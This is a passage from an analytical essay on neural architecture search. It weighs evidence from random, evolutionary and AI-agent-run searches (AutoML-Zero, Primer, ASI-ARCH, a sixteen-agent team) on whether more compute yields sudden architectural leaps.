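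Biderman and Scheirer's general verdict is too strong. Random search did worse than the other methods when Real's team gave them all the same budget and training. Biderman and Scheirer also cite two papers as evidence that baselines "based on random search" remain the best methods, but those papers are about local search, which relies on the scores of similar designs and so is not random search.

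Defenders of NAS point to results on many tasks. In their 2023 survey, White and colleagues say that automated search has outdone the best hand-made architectures on ImageNet, on less studied kinds of data, and on devices with tight limits on memory or response time. In NASNet's results, the clearest of these gains was for phone-sized networks, at 3.1 percentage points. Den Ottelander and colleagues also found that local search gained most over random search on small networks.

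By 2023, researchers were also using NAS for speech recognition, weather prediction and protein folding, among other tasks. For language models, several searches started from an existing transformer and varied settings such as the number and width of its layers. Searches this narrow can find little that is new. Some searches in 2026 instead have a language model write the architecture as code, as in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*.

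### What more money bought

The next table lists the compute used by several searches and the CIFAR-10 error of the networks they found. All the networks are fairly small and were trained with cutout. The figures come from Li and Talwalkar's comparison.

| Search | Cost in GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
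| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Reinforcement learning with shared weights (ENAS) | 6 | 2.91% |
| Random baseline of the DARTS team | 4 | 3.29% |

The evolutionary search used 315 times as much compute as the DARTS rerun, and its network made 8 percent fewer errors, or roughly 3 percent fewer for every tenfold increase in compute. This is only a rough measure because the searches differ in their methods, search spaces and hardware, but the gain is far smaller than tenfold.

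Li and Talwalkar tried the same method with more computation. They increased the training of the shared weights sixfold and scored 11,000 random designs instead of 1,000. They also changed another training setting, but it made almost no difference when they tested it by itself. The average error over four trials fell from 3.45 to 3.04 percent, while the lowest error fell only from 2.98 to 2.90 percent. More computation thus made a bad result less likely but hardly improved the best one. The runs by Real's team similarly levelled off as they approached 20,000 networks.

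Most of the progress in these years came as compute budgets fell. NASNet used less than a tenth as much compute as the first large search and did better, because its designers had chosen a better search space. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* reported using 1,000 times less compute than standard NAS, and *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) described a search almost 10,000 times faster than NASNet's. Among phone-sized networks on ImageNet, *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* lists one with 73.3 percent accuracy from a search of 0.8 GPU-days. NASNet's had 74.0 percent, from a search that took 2,500 times as many GPU-days. Several of the low compute figures leave out repeated trials, so the real savings were smaller, though still very large.

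Shah's premise is therefore right for these searches. Larger budgets brought shrinking gains in accuracy, which is closer to his model with a ceiling than to the Pareto distribution. But none of the budgets came near the billion dollars Ofer imagined. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, the first large search would have cost about $540,000, nearly 2,000 times less. Also, a hand-made network already had an error rate of 2.56 percent, so even a perfect design would have gained only 2.56 percentage points.

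### Why chance did so well

The success of random search gives a rough idea of how common good designs are. In each of Li and Talwalkar's six runs on CIFAR-10, random search with shared weights scored about 20,000 designs and found one with an average error of 3.00 percent or less. If one in 20,000 designs were this good, each run would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and the chance that all six would is only about 6 percent. The true share is therefore probably higher. The DARTS space has about $10^{18}$ designs, so at least 50 trillion of them probably come within about a quarter of a percentage point of the error DARTS achieved.

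A search for a good image network in this space therefore has an enormous number of near misses, as Shah expected. Common designs can still be fragile, but Gambella and colleagues tried single edits on good designs in the same space, and none ruined the design. Together, the two results are strong evidence against the idea that good designs there are both rare and fragile.

These results do not rule out a single exceptional design that nobody has found. The NASNet space has about $10^{35}$ designs, and each run by Real's team tried 20,000 of them. If one isolated design were far better than all the others, evolution, reinforcement learning and random search would almost certainly all have missed it. But it could not have been much better on these tests, because existing networks already made so few errors. It would also have combined familiar parts within an overall plan that people had fixed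 in advance.

Random search also does better in these search spaces than it would elsewhere. White and colleagues explain that most popular spaces draw heavily on the best hand-made designs for the same task. The NASNet team took the good performance of random search as a sign that they had constructed their space well. Researchers who want results without using too much computing time have good reason to choose a space in which most designs work. Someone looking for a new kind of architecture would have to search combinations of more basic parts, and most of those combinations do not work at all.

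## Searches in which most candidates fail

Nearly all programs that combine basic arithmetic operations at random are useless, so searching through them is a harder test of whether small edits can find a working design surrounded by failures.

### Learning programs made from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for complete learning programs, including the training method. Each program has three parts:

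- *Setup* runs once and fills the memory with starting values.
- *Predict* reads the numbers that describe an example and writes down a prediction.
- *Learn* runs after each training example, when the program can also read the right answer, and it may change anything in memory.

After training, only Predict runs, on examples kept out of training. The program's score is its median accuracy over several tasks.

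Each part is a list of instructions such as "multiply scalar 3 by vector 1 and store the result as vector 2". The team allowed 65 operations, all of the kind people typically learn by the end of high school. It left out derivatives, so the search had to find a way to adjust weights without them.

The search starts with a population of empty programs. It uses the evolutionary method that Real's team had used on image networks, this time copying the best of ten randomly drawn programs. It then usually changes the copy by inserting or deleting an instruction, replacing all the instructions in one part with random ones, or changing one detail of an instruction, such as a constant.

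To measure how rare working programs are, the team set four easy problems. The answers were weighted sums of the inputs, with a constant added in two cases. The search had to find either the whole program or only its Learn part. A program counted as working if its error was smaller than that of a hand-written solution. Random search and evolution tried the same total number of programs. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

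| What the search had to find | Working programs among random ones | Success rate of evolution relative to random search | Programs evolution tried per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn part, weighted sum | 1 in $10^6$ | 2.9 times | 340,000 |
| Whole program, weighted sum | 1 in $10^7$ | 5.6 times | 1.8 million |
| Learn part, with constant | 1 in $10^9$ | 150 times | 6.7 million |
| Whole program, with constant | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 23,000 times | 43 million |

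From the first row to the last, working programs became about a million times rarer (based on rounded figures), but evolution needed only about 130 times as many tries. These programs are rare but not isolated, because if evolution could not use their neighbours to find them, it would do no better than random sampling.

The team had made these problems easier by fixing the length of each part and allowing only the operations that a known solution needs. When it moved on to data that no weighted sum could fit, random search found nothing, but evolution found a small two-layer neural network. Given only one task, evolution wrote that task's weights directly into the program. When there were 100 tasks that needed different weights, it produced working code for backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each weight should change.

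### Steps and flat stretches

In a less restricted experiment, the programs had to tell apart pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10. According to Real and Liang's (2020) blog post *AutoML-Zero*, the first useful programs took a weighted sum with fixed weights. The search then found a flawed form of gradient descent, soon corrected it, and made a series of refinements to both prediction and learning.

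Incomplete versions of gradient descent were already useful. One intermediate program calculated its error by dividing its prediction by 1.3 and subtracting the result from the right answer. Correct gradient descent does not divide the prediction, but the program's error usually had the right sign, so the program could still learn. This is a small counterexample to the idea that systems with only part of a key method stay weak.

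Progress came in fairly small steps, each a separate discovery that later programs built on. The best program classified 84.06 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65 percent for a linear model. Real and colleagues then deleted sections of the best program's code one at a time and retuned the constants. Removing the most important section, which adds up the weights from all training steps, lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points. Removing any of three others lowered it by between 0.16 and 1.46 points, and removing either of the other two made no significant difference.

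Between steps there can be long flat stretches in which no edit helps. Suppose an improvement needs $k$ particular edits at once, because any smaller set of them breaks the program. If each of these edits has one chance in 1,000 of appearing in a candidate, independently of the others, the search needs on average

$$1000^k$$

candidates. One edit takes a thousand candidates, two take a million, and four take a trillion. A trillion is the number of programs that one AutoML-Zero experiment evaluated, according to the team's *automl zero humies competition entry*. Under these assumptions, a search needs a thousand times the budget to cross a gap that is one edit wider. A tenfold increase, like the one Shah and Ofer argued about, makes a lucky crossing ten times as likely if the chance was small to begin with, but it rarely makes one probable.

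A search can cross flat stretches much more easily when the first edits do no harm, because a program can then carry a useless instruction until a second edit makes it useful. Harmless edits are common in AutoML-Zero, for instance when an instruction writes to memory that nothing reads. The team kept these altered programs in the population because the next edit might affect them differently.

It also did four things to keep the search from stalling:

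- Separate populations ran on many processors and exchanged programs from time to time.
- A short test run recognized programs that behaved like ones already scored and reused the old score. This made the search four times faster.
- Half of the processors scored programs on handwritten digits instead of photographs.
- The search stopped evaluating weak programs early.

Without any of these four aids, none of 30 runs found a program that beat a plain neural network, while 53 percent of runs did with all four. The aids added variety or saved computation, so the search could try more programs, but they didn't direct it toward particular ones.

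The team also ran a simplified search 100 times at each of three budgets.

| Processors | Average accuracy of the best program | Runs that beat a linear model | Runs that beat a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 70.7% | 59% | 11% |

Ten times the computation raised average accuracy by only about a point, which fits Shah's expectation of small gains. But it made success by a fixed standard several times more likely, as Ofer's argument requires. If a program that beats the linear model counts as a near miss, a single search on ten processors would have had a 23 percent chance of producing one. In this case, dividing the computation among ten such searches would give a 93 percent chance of at least one near miss, compared with 59 percent for a single search using the same total computation.

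Some discoveries hardly depended on luck. When the team allowed only a short training period, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, a technique people already used for fast training. With a longer period, three of 30 did. If every run finds a technique, the search must be able to reach it easily by many different paths.

All of these tasks were tiny, and the searches mostly rediscovered known techniques. Real and Liang wrote in 2020 that they had yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms. The search space could not express convolutions, and the search would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. The experiments show that small edits can find rare programs, but like the image searches, they cannot rule out a much better, isolated program.

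### Searches that start from a working design

Searches for better language models have mostly started from a design that already worked. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) looked for a better recurrent cell. They kept a list of the 100 best cells, which at first held only the LSTM and a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). They altered cells from the list and tested whether each new one could learn the simple task of reading five symbols and repeating them, which a typical LSTM learns in under four minutes.

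Only about 1,000 of 10,000 cells passed, which shows that a search can make progress even when most of its candidates fail. The failure rate does not mean that nine out of ten small edits ruin a recurrent cell, because some of the changes were large and each cell at first got only one random choice of training settings.

The three best cells all resembled the GRU. One of them got 92.1 percent of the symbols right on an arithmetic task, compared with 89.6 percent for the GRU and 89.2 percent for the LSTM. The LSTM was clearly better than all three at language modelling with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that if much better architectures existed, they were not trivial to find.

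A much better architecture, the transformer, appeared two years later. This search could not have found it, because every candidate was a recurrent cell, which passes its memory from one word to the next. The failure of a large search is therefore weak evidence that nothing better exists outside the kinds of designs it covered.

David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le's search for the Evolved Transformer (2019) started from the human-designed transformer. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), that search used 200 of Google's machine-learning chips and cost up to $150,000. The same paper describes a method that costs about $1,250 per search and produced a design that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three out of four comparisons.

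*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) then searched a much less restricted space of programs made from operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares words with each other, was not a ready-made option, though a program could build it from these operations. Of the random programs as long as a transformer, 78 percent became numerically unstable and could not train for more than five minutes. Small trial searches also showed that starting from random programs was not feasible, so the team filled the starting population with copies of the transformer.

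The search tried about 25,000 programs. Most of the improvement came from two changes:

- A transformer layer contains a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer also squares the result, which gives $\max(0,x)^2$.
- Before comparing words, a transformer calculates three sets of numbers for each word, called queries, keys and values. Primer blends each of these numbers with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding words.

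In a model with 500 million weights, Primer matched the original design with 4.2 times less computation. In a model with 1.9 billion weights, it needed a third as much computation as a standard transformer. According to So and colleagues, the saving grows as models are trained with more computation. These two figures do not show that trend, but they come from different set-ups.

Primer's other changes mattered less. The evolved program multiplied some of its numbers by −1.12, which had no meaningful effect, and shared some weights, which generally made results worse. The design worked despite these changes, so it did not depend on every part being exactly right.

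A search's starting point determines how much of its result could be due to luck. Primer's search started with attention already supplied by people, so its success gives no estimate of the chance that a search would find something like the transformer by itself. In AutoML-Zero, a working Learn part of four instructions was a one-in-a-million find, and a transformer is far more complicated, which suggests that a random draw would have almost no chance of producing one.

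A laboratory with a billion dollars would probably start from the best design it had, as the Primer team did. The jump over existing systems would then be only as large as the gain from the search, which for Primer was a three- to fourfold reduction in computation. Starting from empty programs would leave more room for a new kind of design, but the search would first have to rediscover much of what people already know. AutoML-Zero used a trillion candidates to get slightly past a two-layer network. No search described here that started from empty programs beat the best human designs.

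### Taking the LSTM apart

Removing parts from a successful design is another way to test whether it is fragile. The LSTM suits this well because it has several parts whose purpose is not obvious. Its memory $c$ changes at each step $t$ according to

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the new content. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters. An output gate sets how much of the memory the cell passes on. Jozefowicz and colleagues removed each gate in turn and tuned the training settings again. The table gives the percentage of symbols that each version predicted correctly in an arithmetic task and in artificial XML code, in which many of the symbols are random.

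| Version | Arithmetic | XML |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% |
| No output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% |
| No input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% |
| No forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% |
| Simple recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% |

Removing the forget gate left the LSTM no better than a simple recurrent network, while removing the output gate made little difference. How much a part matters also depends on the task. The team called the forget gate relatively unimportant for language modelling, but removing it from their largest models, which were trained with dropout, raised perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8.

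Greff, Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test on speech, handwriting and music in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015). They compared the standard LSTM cell with eight versions, each with one change, and tuned every version separately, using 5,400 runs in total. No version was significantly better than the standard cell. The two most critical parts were the forget gate and the output activation function, which squeezes the memory into a fixed range before the cell passes it on.

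Most of the other parts turned out to be unnecessary. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) describes a cell that keeps only the forget gate and classifies at least as accurately as the standard LSTM. The original LSTM had no forget gate, according to Greff and colleagues. Researchers added it later so that the cell could reset its memory during continuous tasks. A part that is essential to the finished design may therefore have been one of several improvements to a design that already worked.

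The forget gate also needs a suitable starting value. With the usual small random weights it starts near 0.5, so after ten steps only about 0.1 percent of a memory remains. Adding 1 to the gate's input raises its starting value to about 0.73, so about 4 percent remains. In Jozefowicz and colleagues' experiments, this change nearly closed the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. The starting value is part of the training method, not the architecture, and a search that kept the old value could have rejected a good design because of it.

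### Which changes to the transformer survive

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in the same code, trained them the same way, and found that most did not help and only about five brought a meaningful improvement. The helpful changes included a simpler way of keeping numbers within a normal range and an extra multiplication in each layer.

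Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other changes in models with 1.2 billion weights. They compared average scores on 12 tests of language and knowledge and trained the unchanged model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Seven changes made no detectable difference. After a correction for the number of comparisons, two were significantly better than the unchanged model and five significantly worse.

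The best change added 0.9 percentage points to an average of 48.3 percent, while the worst took away 16.1. Researchers had proposed nearly all of the changes as improvements, so they were not random edits. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Even so, 15 of the 19 left the score within about a point of the original. Like the LSTM, the transformer has many parts that designers can alter with little effect, so it has plenty of near misses, although altering a few parts does serious damage.

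The tests included Primer's squared step. It added 0.5 points, which was not significant after the correction, and 0.9 points in a single run with 3 billion weights. The comparison model already had a better version of that step than the original transformer, so the change had less to improve than in 2021.

A design can also work at one size and fail at another. One of the two significant improvements, a different placement of the steps that keep numbers within range, made training collapse in all three attempts when the model had 3 billion weights. A search that used only small models would have chosen it. The seven promising changes that finished training at that size all remained better than the unchanged model, although their ranking changed.

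Prediction error, the usual score in these searches, can also hide a large difference in ability. The worst of the 19 changes replaced the rule that makes a model's attention to different words add up to one. Its error in predicting text was only 2.4 percent higher than the original's, but its average test score fell from 48.3 to 32.2 percent. A search that ranked designs by prediction error, as Primer's did, would have placed it close to the original. None of the changes produced a test score that much better than its prediction error suggested.

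## Architecture searches run by AI agents

Older searches could only combine parts that people had listed in advance. A language model that writes designs as code can use any calculation that code can express, and it can change several parts at once based on text it has read or its own reasoning. Shah's argument about small edits may therefore not apply to searches that use such a model.

People still set limits on these searches. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model designs a starting network and the search space around it, and a conventional architecture search algorithm then searches that space. In other systems, the language model writes every candidate, but only for one part of the network.

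In two detailed experiments, that part was linear attention. A transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. A linear attention model keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles, but the memory can lose details. DeltaNet, a human-made model of this kind, checks what its memory already predicts for each new word and stores only the correction.

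### One cycle of ASI-ARCH

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a system that searched for improvements to DeltaNet. They first published the work in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and revised it in 2026. One cycle goes like this:

1. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four examples from places 11 to 50, and three notes from a collection based on about 100 research papers. It writes new code for the layer and explains the idea behind it.
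2. Another language model compares the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Further checks look for faulty code, excessive computation and leaks, which let the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
3. A network with 20 million weights trains on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the program crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs it. A monitor stops runs that are less than half as fast as DeltaNet or whose loss, the prediction error in training, is abnormally low.
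4. The system scores the trained network.
5. A language model compares the result with those of the parent and sibling designs to work out which change made the difference. Its conclusions go into a shared record, and the weaknesses it identifies determine which research notes the next proposal receives.

The score in the fourth step is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\right]$$

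where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in test results. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each of them into the range from 0 to 1, and $J$ is a language model's opinion of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance, on the same scale.

This is evolutionary search with a language model making the edits. The model's instructions were to make bold changes instead of tweaks, but the new layer also had to fit into the existing network and use little compute on long texts.

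### What 1,773 experiments found

| Size of the network | Designs trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 passed the filters for beating DeltaNet |
| 340 million weights | about 150 | 105 called state of the art |
| 1.3 billion weights | 5 | Best gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet |

Three quarters of the designs passed at the smallest size, whereas most candidates in the searches that started from basic operations failed. The language model started from a working design and could draw on the literature, and its code was checked before training. In a later test using the same language model and number of attempts, OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system, got a valid result from 8.3 percent of its attempts, compared with 37.4 percent for ASI-ARCH.

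At 1.3 billion weights, the best design averaged 52.01 percent over 14 tests, compared with 51.04 percent for DeltaNet and 51.38 percent for Mamba2, a strong human-made design. Its gain over DeltaNet was just under one percentage point, nearly three times Mamba2's gain. Zhao and colleagues measured a similar gain, 0.9 points, for the best of their 19 changes to the transformer.

Most of this gain came from tests that the search had used for feedback. The best design gained 1.52 points over DeltaNet on those eight tests, but only 0.25 on six new ones. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Gated DeltaNet, a human-made successor to DeltaNet, scored almost a point higher than DeltaNet at 340 million weights but lower at 1.3 billion. Much of that reversal came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points lower than DeltaNet. That one test lowered Gated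 DeltaNet's 14-test average by 0.47 points, about half of the best design's total gain.

All five finalists among the new designs trained on the same number of tokens as DeltaNet, but they processed them 18 to 32 percent more slowly and needed at least 40 percent more memory. A DeltaNet trained for as long as the finalists would have processed more text and might have closed some of the gap.

Xu and colleagues report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly as the search went on. That count doesn't measure how large an improvement each one was. If a fixed 6 percent of proposals are good enough to count, roughly the share here, the total rises by about six for every 100 proposals, even if the best design never improves after the first hundred. At that rate, ten times as much computation would produce ten times as many discoveries, but their number wouldn't show how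 much better the best one was.

At 340 million weights, all 105 designs beat Gated DeltaNet, by between 0.27 and 2.48 points, and the second-best was 0.27 points behind the best. The search therefore found many designs that scored nearly as well as its best one. Many of them used the same parts, mainly gates and short convolutions. A language model classified the ideas behind each design. It attributed 48.6 percent of the ideas in the top 105 to the research literature, 44.8 percent to earlier experiments and 6.6 percent to original invention. In the other designs, it classified 10.4 percent of the ideas as original.

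### The rule that discarded outliers

ASI-ARCH immediately discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that a leak was letting the network see the next word it was supposed to predict. This is a sensible precaution, because such an error is much more likely than a breakthrough. But the rule also means that the search could not have reported a genuine improvement of that size.

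An improvement did not have to be especially large to cross the cut-off. DeltaNet with 20 million weights had a loss of 4.57, so the system would have thrown out any design with a loss below about 4.12, which is a fall in perplexity from about 97 to about 61. DeltaNet with 340 million weights had a loss of 3.51, so a design with 20 million weights that performed as well as a DeltaNet 17 times its size would have failed the check. If loss falls by the same amount with each doubling in size, a design that matched a DeltaNet about three and a half times its size would have been at the limit.

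The lowest loss among the 105 designs at the small size was 4.31, 5.9 percent below DeltaNet's. None was close to the cut-off, which suggests that the rule did not split a continuous range of good designs. The gap doesn't show whether any discarded runs were genuine.

Xu and colleagues used a better test at 340 million weights. They changed the later words in a text and checked whether the network's calculations for the earlier words also changed, which would reveal a leak. Running this test on every discarded design would distinguish leaks from real improvements and take little compute compared with training.

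The scoring formula also limited the reward for a large leap. The function $\sigma$ flattens out as improvements grow, and the language model judge's scale set DeltaNet at 5 points and Gated DeltaNet at the maximum of 10, so a far better design could not get a higher mark from that judge than Gated DeltaNet, an existing human-made design. Xu and colleagues flattened the score deliberately so that no single measure would dominate, and they found that the designs kept improving on loss and tests after the score had begun to level off. The scoring, rather than the designs, therefore produced a ceiling like the one in Shah's uniform model.

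The search could also have eliminated designs early if they improve mainly at large sizes. The design with the best test score at 20 million weights ranked in the bottom half of the 105 designs at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at the small size. Some of this change in ranking is probably noise, since the small networks answered at most 500 questions per test, but a filter based on such scores can easily remove a good design.

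### A team of sixteen agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a smaller search with a stronger language model. The search used 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each received a profile of about 2,000 words on a different specialty, such as Bayesian filtering (estimating a changing quantity from noisy data), the stability of dynamical systems, or the management of computer caches. The profiles were meant to keep the agents from all exploring the same kinds of design.

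The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human-made successor to Gated DeltaNet with separate controls for erasing and writing. In each iteration, one agent proposed a change, and two reviewer agents checked its mathematics and novelty. If they approved, the first agent revised the proposal and another agent wrote the code. Each candidate network had about 150 million weights and trained with the same amount of computation. The first agent then recorded what it had learned, both in its private notes and in a record shared with the team.

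After all 16 agents had taken one turn, a formula chose who went next. The agent with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i+0.25\sqrt{\frac{\log\sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

got the turn. Here $\bar r_i$ is agent $i$'s average reward and $N_i$ is its number of completed turns, with recent turns counting more in both. The first term favours agents that have done well, and the second favours those that have had few chances. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one known when its turn began, and the reward was the size of that improvement.

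The score of a design was

$$U=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{L_0-L}{s_L}+\frac{Q-Q_0}{s_Q}+\frac{R-R_0}{s_R}\right)$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting text, $Q$ the accuracy on common-sense questions and $R$ the success at retrieving facts from a text. The zeros mark GDN2's results, and each $s$ is a fixed scale that makes the three measures comparable. This score has no ceiling, so a leap would have raised it as far as the measures themselves allowed. In 80 iterations, the team trained and scored 63 designs. The best, which appeared at iteration 68, scored 1.04, where GDN2 scores 0 by definition.

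### Four agents and one design

The winning design is called Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). GDN2 stores its memory in a matrix, and what it reads from the matrix depends on the current word. CFDN adds a second memory, a vector that makes the same contribution to every reading. Liu and colleagues trace the design through the work of four agents:

- An agent with a linear attention profile added the vector, building on an idea from a published human design.
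- Another agent let the network learn a reference point for addresses in the matrix, which determines what the vector represents.
- An agent with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections to allow for the shifted addresses.
- The next revision corrected the matrix before the vector. This improved text prediction but made common-sense answers and retrieval worse. An agent with a profile in predictive representations took this result as a sign that the order was wrong, reversed it, and produced CFDN.

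The last change was small. When the two memories together make a prediction error $\delta$, the vector takes up part of it first, and the error left for the matrix is

$$\left(1-\frac{c^2\beta}{\kappa}\right)\delta$$

Here $c^2$ sets the weight of the vector, $\beta$ is the average strength of erasing, and $\kappa$ is the scaling factor from the third step. At the start of training, $c^2$ is 1/128 and $\kappa$ is 1. If the erasing controls start half open, the matrix still has to correct 99.6 percent of the error. The limits that Liu and colleagues set on these quantities keep this share above 84 percent throughout training. But the vector does not fade by itself, so small corrections to it can add up over a long text.

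Unlike the simple local search described earlier, which would drop any edit that lowered the score, the agents could follow up a disappointing result because they had a record of what had gone wrong and an idea of why. This helps a search get from one good design to another when the designs in between are worse. But here only one revision in between was worse, and the design before it already worked.

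Only 9 of the 41 revised designs that could be compared with a parent design scored higher than that parent. The agents were making reasoned changes to good designs, but most of the changes didn't help, so the process was more like trial and error than deriving the right design from theory.

### How large was the jump?

CFDN's retrieval score varies considerably with the test used. In the usual test, the model must repeat a fact hidden in a long text. During the search, Liu and colleagues used a quicker version. They gave the model the first token of the answer, supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, and counted a success if its top prediction was right for every remaining token. In the full test, which had more questions and some longer texts, the model had to write the answer itself.

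| Retrieval test | GDN2 | CFDN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test, 150 million weights | 28.91% | 50.00% | 21.09 points |
| Full test, 150 million weights | 25.79% | 29.76% | 3.97 points |
| Full test, 1.3 billion weights | 66.86% | 67.29% | 0.43 points |

Compared with the previous human advance, from Gated DeltaNet to GDN2, CFDN's gain was large on the quick test but very small at 1.3 billion weights. On the quick test, the human advance added 8.99 points, and CFDN's gain was 2.3 times as large. On the full test at the same size, the human advance added 8.85 points, and CFDN's gain was less than half of that. At 1.3 billion weights, the human advance added 11.87 points, and CFDN's gain was one twenty-seventh of that.

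The quick test strongly influenced the search. The scales in the formula for $U$, worked out from the scores of the four models that Liu and colleagues compared, imply that about three quarters of CFDN's total score came from retrieval. The quick test could also be misleading. On the simplest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN raised the success rate from 25 to 98 percent in the quick version but lowered it from 19 to 1 percent in the full version. A likely reason is that the model could continue an answer once it had the first token but often failed to start one. On another task, with texts half as long, CFDN raised the success rate in the full test from 46 to 81 percent, so part of the improvement was real. Some decline between the quick and full tests was to be expected anyway, because the highest scorer of 63 designs probably benefited from noise.

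CFDN's other results at 1.3 billion weights were modestly better than GDN2's. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, compared with 16.05 for GDN2, and its average accuracy on eight common-sense tests was 54.53 percent, compared with 52.65 percent. One of those tests, BoolQ, accounted for more than two fifths of the accuracy gain. Kimi Delta Attention, an older human-made design, scored 53.90 percent, the highest of the three earlier designs in the comparison and only 0.63 points below CFDN. But the improvements carried over to a network more than eight times larger than those in the search, which is good evidence that the agents had found something useful.

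The search also produced designs suited to the measure used to score them. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues scored designs only on text prediction. The winner had a perplexity of 46.40 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 52.33 for CFDN (lower is better). But it did worse than CFDN on Wikipedia text, common-sense questions and retrieval.

### Why single runs prove little

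Liu and colleagues also tested whether how they organized the team mattered, by running the search without the disciplinary profiles, without private memories, and with turns assigned in a fixed order.

| Version of the team | Designs scored | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 63 | 1.04 |
| Fixed order of turns | 68 | 0.76 |
| No private memories | 65 | 0.56 |
| No disciplinary profiles | 67 | 0.54 |

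The run without profiles did not improve on its best score after iteration 22. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that varied backgrounds help a team escape local optima. That may be true, but they report only one run of each version, and a single run can stall by chance.

Suppose that 80 designs have scores drawn at random from the same distribution, so that nothing the team learns makes any difference. The best is then equally likely to come at any point. There is a 22 in 80 chance, or 27.5 percent, that it comes within the first 22 designs and the search seems to stall from then on. And if all four versions of the team were equally good, the full team would still come first about a quarter of the time. (This ignores the fact that two of the variants reused the full team's first 16 iterations.)

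Each design was also trained with only one random seed, so some of the differences between scores could have come from chance in training. Repeating the search several times for each version and retraining the best designs would show whether the profiles helped. The number of successful revisions does not support a simple explanation either, because the full team improved on a parent design less often (9 of 41 cases) than the team with a fixed order (15 of 46) or the team without profiles (12 of 42).

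Xu and colleagues ran a short version of their search twice, with a newer language model and 120 results per run. The two runs ended with similar scores, 2.52 and 2.43 out of a possible 3. In the first run, the best score did not change between the 20th result and the 100th, but it had risen by the 120th. Someone who stopped at the 100th would have concluded that the search was stuck.

### Searches for transformers and training methods

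Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of search in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. In one, called AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to combine building blocks into networks with a few million weights. The team then enlarged the best designs into 14 architectures. Some were variants of the transformer, and others were hybrids that combined it with Mamba, a design that keeps a fixed-size memory. With a billion weights, the best transformer variant improved accuracy by 2.4 percent over Llama 3.2, a human-designed transformer, and the best hybrid improved it by 3.8 percent.

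In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms from scratch, which gave them more freedom than agents had in AIRA-Compose. On two tasks with long inputs, document matching and text classification, their designs came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human results.

Pepe and colleagues report that one of their transformers "scales" 54 percent faster than Llama 3.2, and that a hybrid scales 23 percent faster than Nemotron-2, a human-designed hybrid. Of their claims, this one matters most for a sudden arrival. If it means that performance rises more steeply with computing power, it is a scale-dependent gain, an advantage that grows with training computation. For example, if each tenfold increase in computation cuts the old design's error by 0.10 and the new design's by 0.154, the gap widens by 0.054 with each increase. A modest lead at a billion weights could then become a large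 one in a much bigger model. But their models went only up to 3 billion weights, and a trend over small sizes may not continue. CFDN's lead in retrieval shrank as the model grew.

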